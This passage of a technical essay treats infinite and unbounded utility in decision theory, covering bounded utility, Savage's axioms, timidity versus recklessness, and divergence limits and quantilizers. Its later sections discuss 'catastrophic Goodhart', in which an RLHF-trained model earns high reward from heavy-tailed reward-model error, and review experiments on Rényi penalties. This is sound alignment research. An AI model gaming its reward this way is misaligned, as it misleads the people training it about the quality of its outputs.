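To compare the three approaches, suppose one person lives in each year, starting with person 1. We can give one unit of welfare either to person 1 or to every person after the first thousand. The time weights fall by 1 percent from each person to the next. The distance weights are proportional to 1/(d + 1)², where d is the number of places from the centre. Since the universal distribution is uncomputable, we replace it with a simple code that uses 2k − 1 bits for a number with k binary digits.

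| Weights | One unit for person 1 | One unit for everyone after person 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, not normalized | 1 | ∞ |
| Time | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Distance from person 1 | 0.61 | 0.0006 |
| Distance from person 2,001 | 0.0000001 | 0.9998 |
| Description length | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Equal weights favour benefiting infinitely many people over benefiting one. The time weights make a benefit to one person worth more than 200 times the same benefit to infinitely many others, and the description weights make it worth about 500 times as much. The distance weights can favour either choice, depending on where the centre is.

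Unlike the weights from the simple code, those from the universal distribution do not fall steadily along the list. The number 10^100 has a very short description for its size, so person 10^100 would count for far more than almost anyone whose number has a hundred arbitrary digits.

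## Bounded utility as a remedy

Weights that add up to one keep total welfare finite, but almost everyone in an infinite population then counts for very little. Bounded utility involves a similar trade-off for prizes. An extra dollar, year or life can always add some utility, but the additions shrink so fast that no prize's utility exceeds a fixed limit.

### A price for the St. Petersburg ticket

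Suppose that winning x dollars has utility

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100)

This is 0 for winning nothing, 0.63 for $100 and 0.99995 for $1,000, and it never reaches 1. The St. Petersburg ticket pays $2^n with probability 1/2^n, so its expected utility is

1/2 × u(2) + 1/4 × u(4) + 1/8 × u(8) + … = 0.0099 + 0.0098 + 0.0096 + … ≈ 0.068

Winning $7 for certain has the same expected utility as holding the ticket, so the ticket is worth about $7. Prizes above $1,000 contribute all but $9 of the infinite expected payoff, yet only about 3 percent of the expected utility.

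The figure of 0.068 is also the probability that the ticket pays at least as much as a random target drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of $100. The target is at most $x with probability 1 − exp(−x/100).

Someone with this utility function can compare gambles whose expected payoffs are all infinite. Doubling every prize raises the ticket's value to about $12.30, and a one-half chance of playing the original game is worth about $3.40. If Lin had this utility function, she would carry out her plan to exchange tickets. Whatever ticket B turned out to pay, the stranger's offer would be worth at least $102, and her own ticket would still be worth only $7.

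If utility is bounded and probabilities are countably additive, the terms of an expected utility add up to the same total in any order and any grouping. A gamble's expected utility is then the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities given each answer to a question, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle holds. This also blocks Christiano's stronger proof, which depends on getting opposite verdicts from two ways of grouping the same gamble's outcomes.

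An upper bound on utility is not enough if losses can grow without limit. The formula for u has no lower bound when x is negative, so a St. Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes would have an expected utility of minus infinity. Even bounding utility on both sides does not guarantee a preference distribution, because Z(β) is still infinite when infinitely many outcomes have equal base weights.

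### Savage's seventh axiom

Some arguments go further and conclude that rational utilities must be bounded. One starts from the axioms Leonard Savage published in 1954, which concern preferences among acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility with their own probabilities, even though the axioms refer to neither probabilities nor utilities. Peter Fishburn later proved that these utilities must be bounded by comparing two St. Petersburg gambles.

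Suppose there is an outcome of utility 2^n for every n. Let f be an act that yields utility 2^n with probability 1/2^n. Let g be the same act, except that it yields utility 4 in the states where f yields 2.

1. g is better than f, because it is better in states that have positive probability and the same in all others.
2. Like every St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility, f is better than any single outcome.
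3. Savage's seventh axiom implies that if f is at least as good as every outcome g could yield, then f is at least as good as g. By step 2, it is, which contradicts step 1.

Savage's first six axioms allow unbounded utility, but they guarantee that expected utility matches preference only for acts with finitely many outcomes. Adding the seventh axiom extends this guarantee to acts with infinitely many outcomes, but it also requires utility to be bounded.

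We can also read the proof as an argument against the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes changing them so that some acts have no utility, just as some functions have no integral. Anyone who still prefers the original axioms because they imply a bound needs an independent reason for wanting one. In *Unbounded Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1975) himself gave axioms that allow unbounded utility for collections of gambles that all have finite expected utilities. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) replaced the bound with truncation-continuity, which roughly means that cutting off a gamble's outcomes far enough out does not reverse a preference. This condition admits normal distributions and any others with a finite mean.

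The disagreement is therefore about whether rational preferences must cover every gamble. If they don't have to, unbounded utility is consistent, but someone offered a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility can't use the theory to decide whether to take it.

### Acts that tie with better ones

A defect in Savage's axioms also weakens their authority. Savage counted every set of states as an event, and his axioms yield probabilities that need only be finitely additive. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Li 2026) presents a proof by Li and Jingni Yang that such probabilities conflict with dominance.

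Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers. Under Savage's axioms, any event with positive probability divides into smaller events with positive probability. A single state cannot be divided, so each state has probability zero, although together they have probability one. Compare an act that yields utility 0.5 in every state with an act that yields 0.5 + 1/(10n) in state n. The second act is better in every state. But the first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and after them the second act's advantage is less than 0.0001. Leaving out more states makes the remaining advantage as small as we like, so the difference in expected utility is zero, and Savage's axioms require indifference between the two acts.

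Wakker and Maxwell Stinchcombe found related failures in the 1990s. Li's theorem covers every probability assignment the axioms allow on a countable list of states. For uncountably many states, it also requires the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption about which sets exist. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) identifies the same two ingredients: an event of positive probability made up of pieces that each have probability zero, and improvements whose utility gains shrink towards zero.

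A reader of Li's post noted that this construction depends on probabilities being only finitely additive, and asked whether any counterexample remains if probabilities are countably additive and only suitable sets of states count as events. Li replied that the theorem would not apply then, but that Savage's theory would no longer cover every conceivable act. The defect is limited in that the axioms never rank the worse act above the better one, and ties like these cannot arise between acts with finitely many outcomes.

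The repair does not remove the bound, because Fishburn's two gambles need only a list of events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which countable additivity allows. Countable additivity is also the assumption under which bounded utility satisfies the countable principles.

### Infinite mixtures

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms take probabilities as given, and their original theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. In that setting, unbounded utility satisfies all the axioms. Kosonen explains that it violates Continuity once infinite gambles are included. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. If A is a St. Petersburg ticket with prizes in utility, B is a certain $1,000 and C is nothing, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of A has infinite expected utility. The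 same is true of any smaller nonzero chance, so no chance of A is small enough to be worse than B.

Russell and Isaacs do not accept that rationality requires Continuity. Continuity rules out anything being infinitely better than something else, and they think its main attraction is that it simplifies the mathematics. They also reject James Joyce's argument that infinite utility violates dominance. If there is only one positive infinity, a one-half chance of an infinitely good prize has the same value as getting the prize for certain. They reply that this shows only that more than one infinity is needed.

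Their own requirement, Countable Independence, restates the Countable Sure Thing Principle for random choices among gambles. A St. Petersburg ticket violates it because the ticket is both a random choice among its prizes and a random choice among copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so Countable Independence would imply that the ticket is better than itself.

Russell and Isaacs show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when sequences of bounded numbers can represent them. We compare the sequences in dictionary order, by the first entry where they differ. For the person who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park, the entries are the chances of the aquarium and the park, in that order, so (0.3, 0) ranks above (0.29, 0.71). No single real-valued utility function can represent these preferences.

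A bound on ordinary utility is therefore sufficient for the countable principles but not necessary. But this doesn't help most people who object to bounds, because they usually want each additional year or life to count as much as the last, and the total then grows without limit within a single entry.

### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years but is 0.1 percent less likely to work. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

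The table applies the earlier utility function u to years instead of dollars:

| Trades accepted | Years | Chance of working | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.99696 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99601 |

Someone with this utility function makes three trades and refuses the fourth. Beckstead and Thomas call such preferences timid, meaning that for any drop in probability, however small, there is some payoff for which no larger payoff would make up for the drop. Someone who makes all the trades is reckless. For any sure payoff, they prefer an arbitrarily small chance of some larger one. The remaining option is to have intransitive preferences, preferring each ticket to the one before it but not the last to the first.

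These are the only options. If preferences are not timid, a large enough payoff can always outweigh a small drop in probability. Repeating this trade takes us from a guaranteed payoff, through a series of gambles each better than the last, to a payoff with as small a probability as we like. By transitivity, that final gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff.

An expected utility maximizer must be either timid, if utility has an upper bound, or reckless, if it does not. A different attitude to risk does not remove this choice. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious person might treat a probability p as p², so a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but if utility is unbounded, a large enough prize still outweighs any sure thing.

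Timidity can require what looks like excessive caution. Under u, a certain 1,000 is better than a 99.99 percent chance of 10^100, because the certain 1,000 has a utility of 0.99995 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9999. Raising the payoff from 1,000 to 10^100 adds only 0.000045, less than the 0.0001 lost through the risk of getting nothing. Someone with this utility function would keep the 1,000 rather than take any gamble with more than about one chance in 22,000 of yielding nothing, however large the prize. That may be reasonable for dollars, but it is hard to defend if the numbers are lives saved.

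Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that the problem is worse. There is a 10 percent chance that a golden ticket comes up, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. A modified machine saves 10,000 lives but has a 1 percent failure rate, and when it fails it saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. Each change looks like a clear improvement, but after a thousand changes the machine saves nobody when it fails. The total chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, and a chooser with timid preferences may not accept that drop for any number of lives. With u, the chooser accepts the first change but refuses the second.

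Bounded utility can also produce extreme aversion to risk at ordinary probabilities. Suppose a coin flip gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the upper bound, raising the years to 10^80 would not make up for one more second of misery on tails. A lower bound has the reverse effect. In Kosonen's example, a second lollipop on tails can make up for a vast increase in the number of unhappy lives on heads.

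Another cost is that the best choice can depend on people whom nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose there were 1,000 good lives in the past with probability 0.999, and otherwise none. One act adds 1,000 good lives if the reports are true, and another adds 10 if they are false. Applied to the total number of lives, u makes the first act worth 0.000045 and the second 0.000095. The second act wins even though it offers a far smaller chance of a far smaller benefit. (If the past were known, it would not affect the ranking under this particular function, because it would shrink every gain by the same factor.)

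Recklessness has its own problems, even for people who do not maximize expected utility. For any starting prize, a reckless chooser prefers a 1/2 chance of some larger prize to the starting prize for certain. They also prefer a 1/4 chance of a third prize to the second for certain, a 1/8 chance of a fourth to the third, and so on. Combining these chances gives a gamble that is better than every prize it can yield, much like the St. Petersburg ticket. Reckless choosers must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for certain, because the same chance of a large enough finite payoff would be better.

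Beckstead and Thomas do not explore intransitivity in depth. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that we can set it aside in those cases, as people have done for most of history. This avoids the inconsistency, but the person on the deathbed still has to decide when to stop trading.

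Intuitions about large numbers may deserve little trust. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as another would to save 20,000. This undermines one of the main attractions of bounding utility, the feeling that it is foolish to pay for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

### How high the limit should be

The upper limit of u is 1, but the unit of utility is arbitrary, so only the limit's size relative to ordinary goods matters. Here the limit is about 100 times the utility of the first dollar, so no prize with a probability below about 1 percent is worth giving up a certain dollar. Replacing the 100 in the formula with a larger number raises the limit relative to ordinary goods. In the table, x stands for dollars in the St. Petersburg game, years in the devil's trades, and happy days in Bostrom's mugging.

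| Number in the formula | Value of the St. Petersburg ticket | Trades with the devil | Hands the mugger the wallet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7 | 3 | no |
| 10^6 | $20 | 7 | no |
| 10^100 | $332 | 101 | yes |

After 101 trades, the devil's ticket still has a 90 percent chance of working. A very high limit therefore confines timidity to enormous payoffs, but it leaves Pascal vulnerable to the mugger. A low limit protects him but makes him timid about payoffs that seem well worth a small risk. Even with a low limit, as Kosonen points out, he would pay the mugger something, because a tiny chance of getting close to the limit has some value. He would not pay everything he has in one encounter, but he could lose it all over repeated encounters.

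The axioms do not determine which row of this table to use. For an individual, the choice of limit is no more arbitrary than the relative value of Bangkok and Cardiff, since the chooser's own preferences settle both. We can ask the chooser how small a chance of an arbitrarily large prize would still be worth a guaranteed dollar. Appealing to preferences works less well in ethics, where people disagree about which preferences are right and none of these limits seems special.

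### Preferences that no bounded function fits

Yudkowsky, who wants life without any upper limit, objects that the utility function is "not up for grabs". A theory of choice should help people get what they want, and wanting less just to avoid a paradox would defeat that purpose.

Vann McGee similarly objects that if utility is bounded, a person would give up a thousand years of bliss for a chocolate bar today, provided the bliss started far enough in the future. Under u, if the bar adds a billionth of a unit of utility, someone who already expects to live 2,100 years would prefer the bar to a thousand more years. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. If we instead count its pleasure in the formula as a few extra minutes of happy life, the thousand years are always better.

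A more general reply to Yudkowsky is that a utility function only summarizes preferences. Someone's wish for ever more life may be fixed, but it mostly concerns gambles with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded utility causes no contradiction. Fishburn proved that no one can extend those preferences to every infinite gamble while obeying all of Savage's axioms. The person must then change some preferences, give up an axiom or leave some gambles unranked, and the proof does not determine which.

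### Counting every life equally

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so an additional life of a given quality always adds the same value. A total utilitarian could still have a bounded utility function by treating utility as distinct from value. They would rank outcomes by total welfare and use a bounded function of that total only to rank gambles. Saving a second million lives would then be as good as saving the first million, but it would justify taking less risk.

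Kosonen shows that this view violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose Alice is the only person who exists, and she can either have a welfare of 50 for certain or flip a coin for 110 or 0. If expected welfare measures what is good for her, the flip is better for her, because its expected welfare is 55. But if we apply u to total welfare, the certain 50 has an expected utility of 0.39 and the flip has 0.33, so the view favours the certain option even though it is worse for Alice.

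The conflict remains if Alice is herself averse to risk. Suppose u also measures what is good for her, and the coin flip is now for 200 or 0. Its expected utility is 0.43, so it is better for her than a certain 50. Now add other people, whose total welfare is 1,000 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice does:

| Alice's choice | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected utility of the total |
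|---|---|---|---|
| Flip for 200 or 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Certain 50 | 1,050 | 50 | 0.70 |

On heads, the total is so close to the limit that Alice's extra 150 adds almost nothing. The certain option therefore ranks higher, even though it is worse for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

Kosonen proves that if the utility of total welfare has both an upper and a lower limit, the conflict arises whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Alice might face an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of welfare. If taking this chance were at least as good overall as declining it, whatever the total welfare of other people, each step up in the total would have to add at least as much utility as the last, so there could be no upper limit. If declining were always at least as good, there could be no lower limit. The overall ranking of the two options therefore depends on how well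 off other people are, so it must sometimes go against Alice's interests.

A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 explains the conflict. If expected utility measures both what is good for each person and what is good overall, and a Pareto principle holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, this sum is unbounded, even if no individual's utility can exceed 1.

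If the number of people has a limit, the sum is bounded without further adjustment, but the limit could be so high that tiny chances of helping vast populations would still dominate. Average utilitarianism also avoids the conflict, because an average of bounded utilities is bounded, but it sometimes favours adding people with bad lives over adding a larger number of people with good ones. Kosonen finds that ignoring small probabilities also violates Ex Ante Pareto.

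## Temperature and limits on departure from a base distribution

Tempering limits how far a chooser may depart from a base distribution, without changing the utility function as bounding does. This reduces the influence of rare outcomes with enormous utilities. Whether the reduction is enough depends on how rare those outcomes are and how one measures the departure.

### The price of departing from the base

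Suppose a chooser can bring about any probability distribution p over the outcomes. If the chooser does nothing, the outcomes follow a base distribution b, and each nat of KL divergence from b costs 1/β units of utility. The chooser then maximizes

score of p = expected utility − KL(p‖b)/β

A high temperature means a small β, and so a high price per nat.

The preference distribution q has the highest score. Since q(x) = b(x) × exp(β × u(x))/Z(β), the logarithm of p(x)/q(x) equals the logarithm of p(x)/b(x), minus β × u(x), plus ln Z(β). Averaging over p gives

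KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖b) − β × expected utility + ln Z(β)

and therefore

score of p = ln Z(β)/β − KL(p‖q)/β

The last term is zero when p = q and lowers the score otherwise, so the maximum score is ln Z(β)/β, and only q achieves it. This result is the Gibbs variational principle. Dymetman notes that researchers in physics, control theory and machine learning found it independently.

Suppose the walker's three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2 and a base probability of 1/3 each, and β is 1:

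| Distribution | Expected utility | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference distribution | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Always walking free | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The best score, 1.31, is ln Z(1).

If Z(β) is infinite, the score has no upper limit. The chooser can use the preference distribution over only the first N outcomes. The score is then (ln Z_N)/β, where Z_N is the sum of the first N terms of the partition function, and it grows without bound as N increases. For example, let outcome n have base probability 1/2^n and utility n, and let β be ln 2. Every term of the partition function is then 1, so Z_N = N. Spreading the probability evenly over the first 1,024 outcomes gives a score of 10, and over the first million, about 20.

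### When a higher temperature helps

Raising the temperature solves the problem in that example. The table shows the best distribution at several values of β.

| β | Expected utility | KL divergence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.012 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 5.69 | 1.30 | 3.09 |
| 0.69 | 318 | 214 | 8.35 |
| ln 2 (about 0.693) | no best distribution | | infinite |

Selecting outcome n requires about n × ln 2 nats of divergence from the base distribution and yields n units of utility. When β is below ln 2, the divergence grows faster than β times the utility.

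If outcome n has utility n² instead, the partition function diverges for every positive β, so no temperature is high enough to make the distribution normalizable. Doubling the penalty per nat of divergence from the base distribution only doubles the value of n beyond which the utility exceeds the total penalty.

A higher temperature can even do harm if the base weights add up to infinity. Suppose that every whole number has a base weight of 1 and outcome n has utility −ln n. With these weights, the KL term is just the entropy with its sign reversed, so

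score of p = expected utility + entropy/β

The chooser gets a bonus for spreading probability across outcomes, and the bonus grows with the temperature. The best achievable score is 0.25 when the inverse temperature β is 2, and 2.14 when β is 1.1. When β is 1 or less, the score has no upper limit. Tempering moves the choice distribution towards the base distribution, but there is no base distribution here because equal weights on infinitely many outcomes cannot be normalized.

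### How much protection a bound gives

With a base distribution and bounded utility, the best score is finite at every temperature. But the preference distribution can still depart very far from the base. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. The partition function is an average of the exponentials, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. It follows that

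exp(−β × R) ≤ q(x)/b(x) ≤ exp(β × R)

When β × R is 1, an outcome can become at most 2.72 times as probable as it was under the base distribution. When β × R is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

The utilities in the exponential version of Pascal's mugging were bounded, yet at β = 1 an outcome with a base probability of 10^-30 and a utility of 1,000 received almost all the probability. To keep its probability below one in a million, β × R must be below about 55, so β must be below 0.055. Knowing that utility is bounded therefore tells us little about the preference distribution unless we also know β × R.

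### Large gains from tiny departures

Instead of penalizing each nat of KL divergence, one can set a fixed limit on the total. This also fails when the utilities are n². For example, one can scale the base probabilities 1/2^n down by one part in a million and add the freed probability to outcome 10,000.

Moving a millionth of the probability to outcome 10,000, which has utility 100 million, raises expected utility from 6 to about 106. Putting all the probability on that outcome would give a KL divergence from the base distribution of 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931 nats. Because KL divergence is convex, mixing in a millionth of that distribution gives a divergence at most a millionth as large, or about 0.007 nats.

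Going further down the list makes the bargain better:

| Outcome | Probability moved | KL divergence, at most | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^-6 | 0.007 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10^-9 | 0.0007 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10^-12 | 0.00007 | 10,000 |

The chooser can thus obtain any expected utility while staying as close to the base distribution as we like, in terms of KL divergence.

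*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the mean of any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be made arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence from the original distribution arbitrarily small. The proof raises the total probability of values above a high threshold t from p to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities. This adds roughly c or more to the mean, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, however large c is.

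They also proved that a limit on KL divergence does work for light tails. The variational principle gives a short proof. No score exceeds ln Z(β)/β, so

expected utility ≤ (ln Z(β) + KL(p‖b))/β

for every β at which Z is finite. If outcome n has utility n, setting β to 0.1 shows that a departure of 0.007 nats can't raise the expected utility above 2.18, from a starting value of 2.

A limit on departure from the base distribution bounds expected utility only if Z(β) is finite for some positive β, and we can use whichever such β gives the best bound. A penalty of 1/β per nat of departure requires Z to be finite at that particular β. When outcome n has utility n, a penalty with β = 1 is too weak to give a finite optimum, but a limit of 0.007 nats still gives one.

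### Stricter limits

Moving a millionth of the probability to outcome 10,000 makes that outcome about 10^3004 times as probable as before. KL divergence takes the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 6,918, and multiplies it by one millionth. Other measures of departure give large ratios more weight.

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the ratio p(x)/b(x) and 1, using the base probabilities. For the same move, it is about 10^2998. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gain in expected utility by

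√(chi-squared divergence × variance of utility under b)

The variance of n² under the base distribution is 114. A chi-squared limit of 1 therefore allows a gain of at most 10.7.

This works only if the variance is finite. Suppose outcome n has utility 1.5^n, which has a mean of 3 under the base distribution but an infinite variance. Moving a probability of 0.1/2^100 to outcome 200 produces a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01 but adds about 13,000 to the expected utility. Later outcomes allow even larger gains.

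A still stricter rule caps the ratio itself, so that no outcome can become more than C times as probable as it was under the base distribution. If no utility is negative, the expected utility can then be at most C times its base value. With a cap of 10, the expected utility of 1.5^n is at most 30.

Quantilizers limit departure from a base distribution in this way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for them. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. No action can become more than ten times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If the utilities are n² and the chooser can select outcomes directly, the top tenth consists of every outcome from 5 upwards and part of outcome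 4, and the quantilizer's expected utility is 29.75.

Rényi divergences connect these measures. For an order α above 1, the divergence is

D_α(p‖b) = ln(sum of b(x) × (p(x)/b(x))^α)/(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-squared divergence), and as α approaches infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to base probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best distribution under a limit on Rényi divergence, assuming that utility has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), where the moment of order k is the expectation of |u(x)|^k. A limit with α = 2 requires a finite second moment, while one with α = 10 requires only a finite moment of order 1.11.

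Except when the limit is loose enough to put everything on the best outcomes, the solution multiplies each base probability by a power of utility:

p(x) is proportional to b(x) × (u(x) − t)^(1/(α−1))

Outcomes with utility below the threshold t get probability zero. Extreme rewards have limited influence because the method uses a power, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. Zhang and colleagues say that the truncation limits this influence, but it removes low rewards, not high ones.

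Some divergences are weaker than KL. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a family that includes KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Moving a probability of 0.001 to a single outcome increases this swapped divergence by at most about 0.001 nats, however rare the outcome was. If outcome n has utility n, moving that much probability to outcome one million raises expected utility by about 1,000. Wu and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this problem can't arise in their analysis.

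The table assumes base probabilities of 1/2^n and utilities with a lower limit.

| Limit on | What the utilities need | Utilities for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, swapped | an upper limit | n |
| KL divergence | a finite exponential moment for some positive β | n² |
| Chi-squared divergence | a finite second moment | 1.5^n |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | a finite moment of order 4/3 | 1.9^n |
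| Largest ratio | a finite mean | 2^n |

With utilities 2^n, the base distribution is itself a St. Petersburg gamble. Its expected utility is infinite even if the chooser does not depart from it, so limiting departure cannot help.

These conditions apply to limits, and a Rényi penalty is much weaker than a Rényi limit. If all the probability goes to outcome N, the Rényi divergence from the base is N ln 2 for every order. With utilities n², the chooser's score is N² − (N ln 2)/β, which grows without bound. A penalty proportional to Rényi divergence therefore fails here at every order and every temperature, just as a KL penalty does. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence works because it is 2^N − 1 for the same distribution, which grows faster than N².

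### Tail measurements in reward models

These conditions matter in practice because developers train language models on learned utility functions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, usually with a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The reference model provides the base distribution.

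Kwa and colleagues treat the learned reward as the sum of a true utility and an error. If the error has a heavy upper tail and the true utility does not, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Its true utility then stays close to the reference model's, because a small divergence can't raise a light-tailed quantity by much. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

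One test of whether real rewards have heavy tails used two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia rewards for random sequences and the Starling rewards for Llama's texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. The Starling rewards for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

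Random samples rarely include extreme values, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about exp(−1,340). Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama's distribution and raise the average reward by about 0.026. For comparison, the move to outcome 10,000 required 0.007 nats and raised the average by 100.

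This is good evidence against a heavy tail in the range the search explored. It is weaker evidence about the most extreme rewards, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A reward over finitely many sequences always has a maximum, so it can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, what matters is whether the rewards resemble a heavy-tailed distribution up to very high values.

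Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They expect trouble if developers apply a bounded function to the average reward, because once the reward nears its limit, the remaining gains come from reducing the KL divergence to zero. They also expect trouble from the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target.

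### Rényi penalties in training

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. They then used a stronger reward model, which played no part in the training, to score responses to 128 separate prompts. The paper calls these scores the "gold reward", but they are a proxy for human judgment.

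Before training, each reward was standardized, then its size was raised to the power κ (1, 6, 8 or 10) and its sign was kept. With κ = 8, standardized rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. The order of the responses stays the same, but the relative gaps between their rewards change, so the new rewards express different preferences among gambles.

The tail parameter θ measures the effect. The probability of a reward larger than t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), so a bell curve has θ = 2 and any θ below 1 means a heavy tail. If the original rewards follow a bell curve, the transformed ones have θ = 2/κ:

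| κ | Tail parameter θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/5 |

To check the transformation, they averaged exp(s × reward) over a sample for various values of s. At s = −0.4, raising the rewards to the power 8 increased this average from 1.80 to 5.77 million in the run with a KL penalty. But a negative s gives the most weight to very low rewards, so this increase reflects the lower tail of the reward distribution, whereas catastrophic Goodhart depends on the upper tail.

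With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the reference model, while the gold reward rose then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward usually rose then levelled off. A second experiment searched for nonsensical token sequences that scored highly on a different reward model. The score from a separate reward model again rose then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

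They also proved that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for every positive θ. If the limit is ε, the gain over the reference model is at most

C × (2^(1/θ) × (ε + K)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the scale of the rewards and K depends on α and θ. The bound is loose. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the theorem's conditions make K about 9.1, so the bound is about 335 × C even when ε is zero and the true gain is zero.

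The theorem doesn't explain the benefit seen in the experiments, because it concerns a fixed limit and the experiments used a penalty. With infinitely many possible responses and a heavy upper tail, a Rényi penalty would leave the reward unbounded. Responses in the main experiment had at most 128 tokens, so the reward could not become infinite there.

One possible source is the strength of the penalty. For small departures, a Rényi divergence of order α is about α times the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for every order, so the order-10 penalty was initially about ten times as strong as the KL penalty. Runs with larger KL coefficients would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the strength. Their check with another heavy-tailed noise does not separate the two effects either, because it used only orders from 2 to 10 and had no KL run.

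Developers can also cap the probability ratio without any penalty, by sampling n responses from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest reward. No response can become more than n times as probable as it was under the base distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100.

### When the utility function is wrong

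A finite optimum can still be bad if the utility function leaves something out. Ratio caps give some protection against this. Suppose a trading system's utility function counts profits but ignores the damage from market crashes. If human traders cause an average of $1 of such damage per trade, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their trades causes at most an average of $10 per trade. MIRI reports that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. The guarantee requires the hidden damage to have a finite average under the base distribution, as the cap on expected utility did.

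Caps also multiply over repeated decisions. After ten independent choices by a 0.1-quantilizer, a particular sequence of actions can be 10^10 times as probable as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which quantilizers do badly, along with cases where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A cap on harm does not ensure any benefit. Suppose the true utility of an action is 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the measured utility adds an independent error. The error is always at least 1, and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for larger x. It has a finite mean but a heavy tail. A quantilizer that selects the actions with the highest measured utility gets these results:

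| Fraction of actions kept | Lowest measured utility kept | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 5 |
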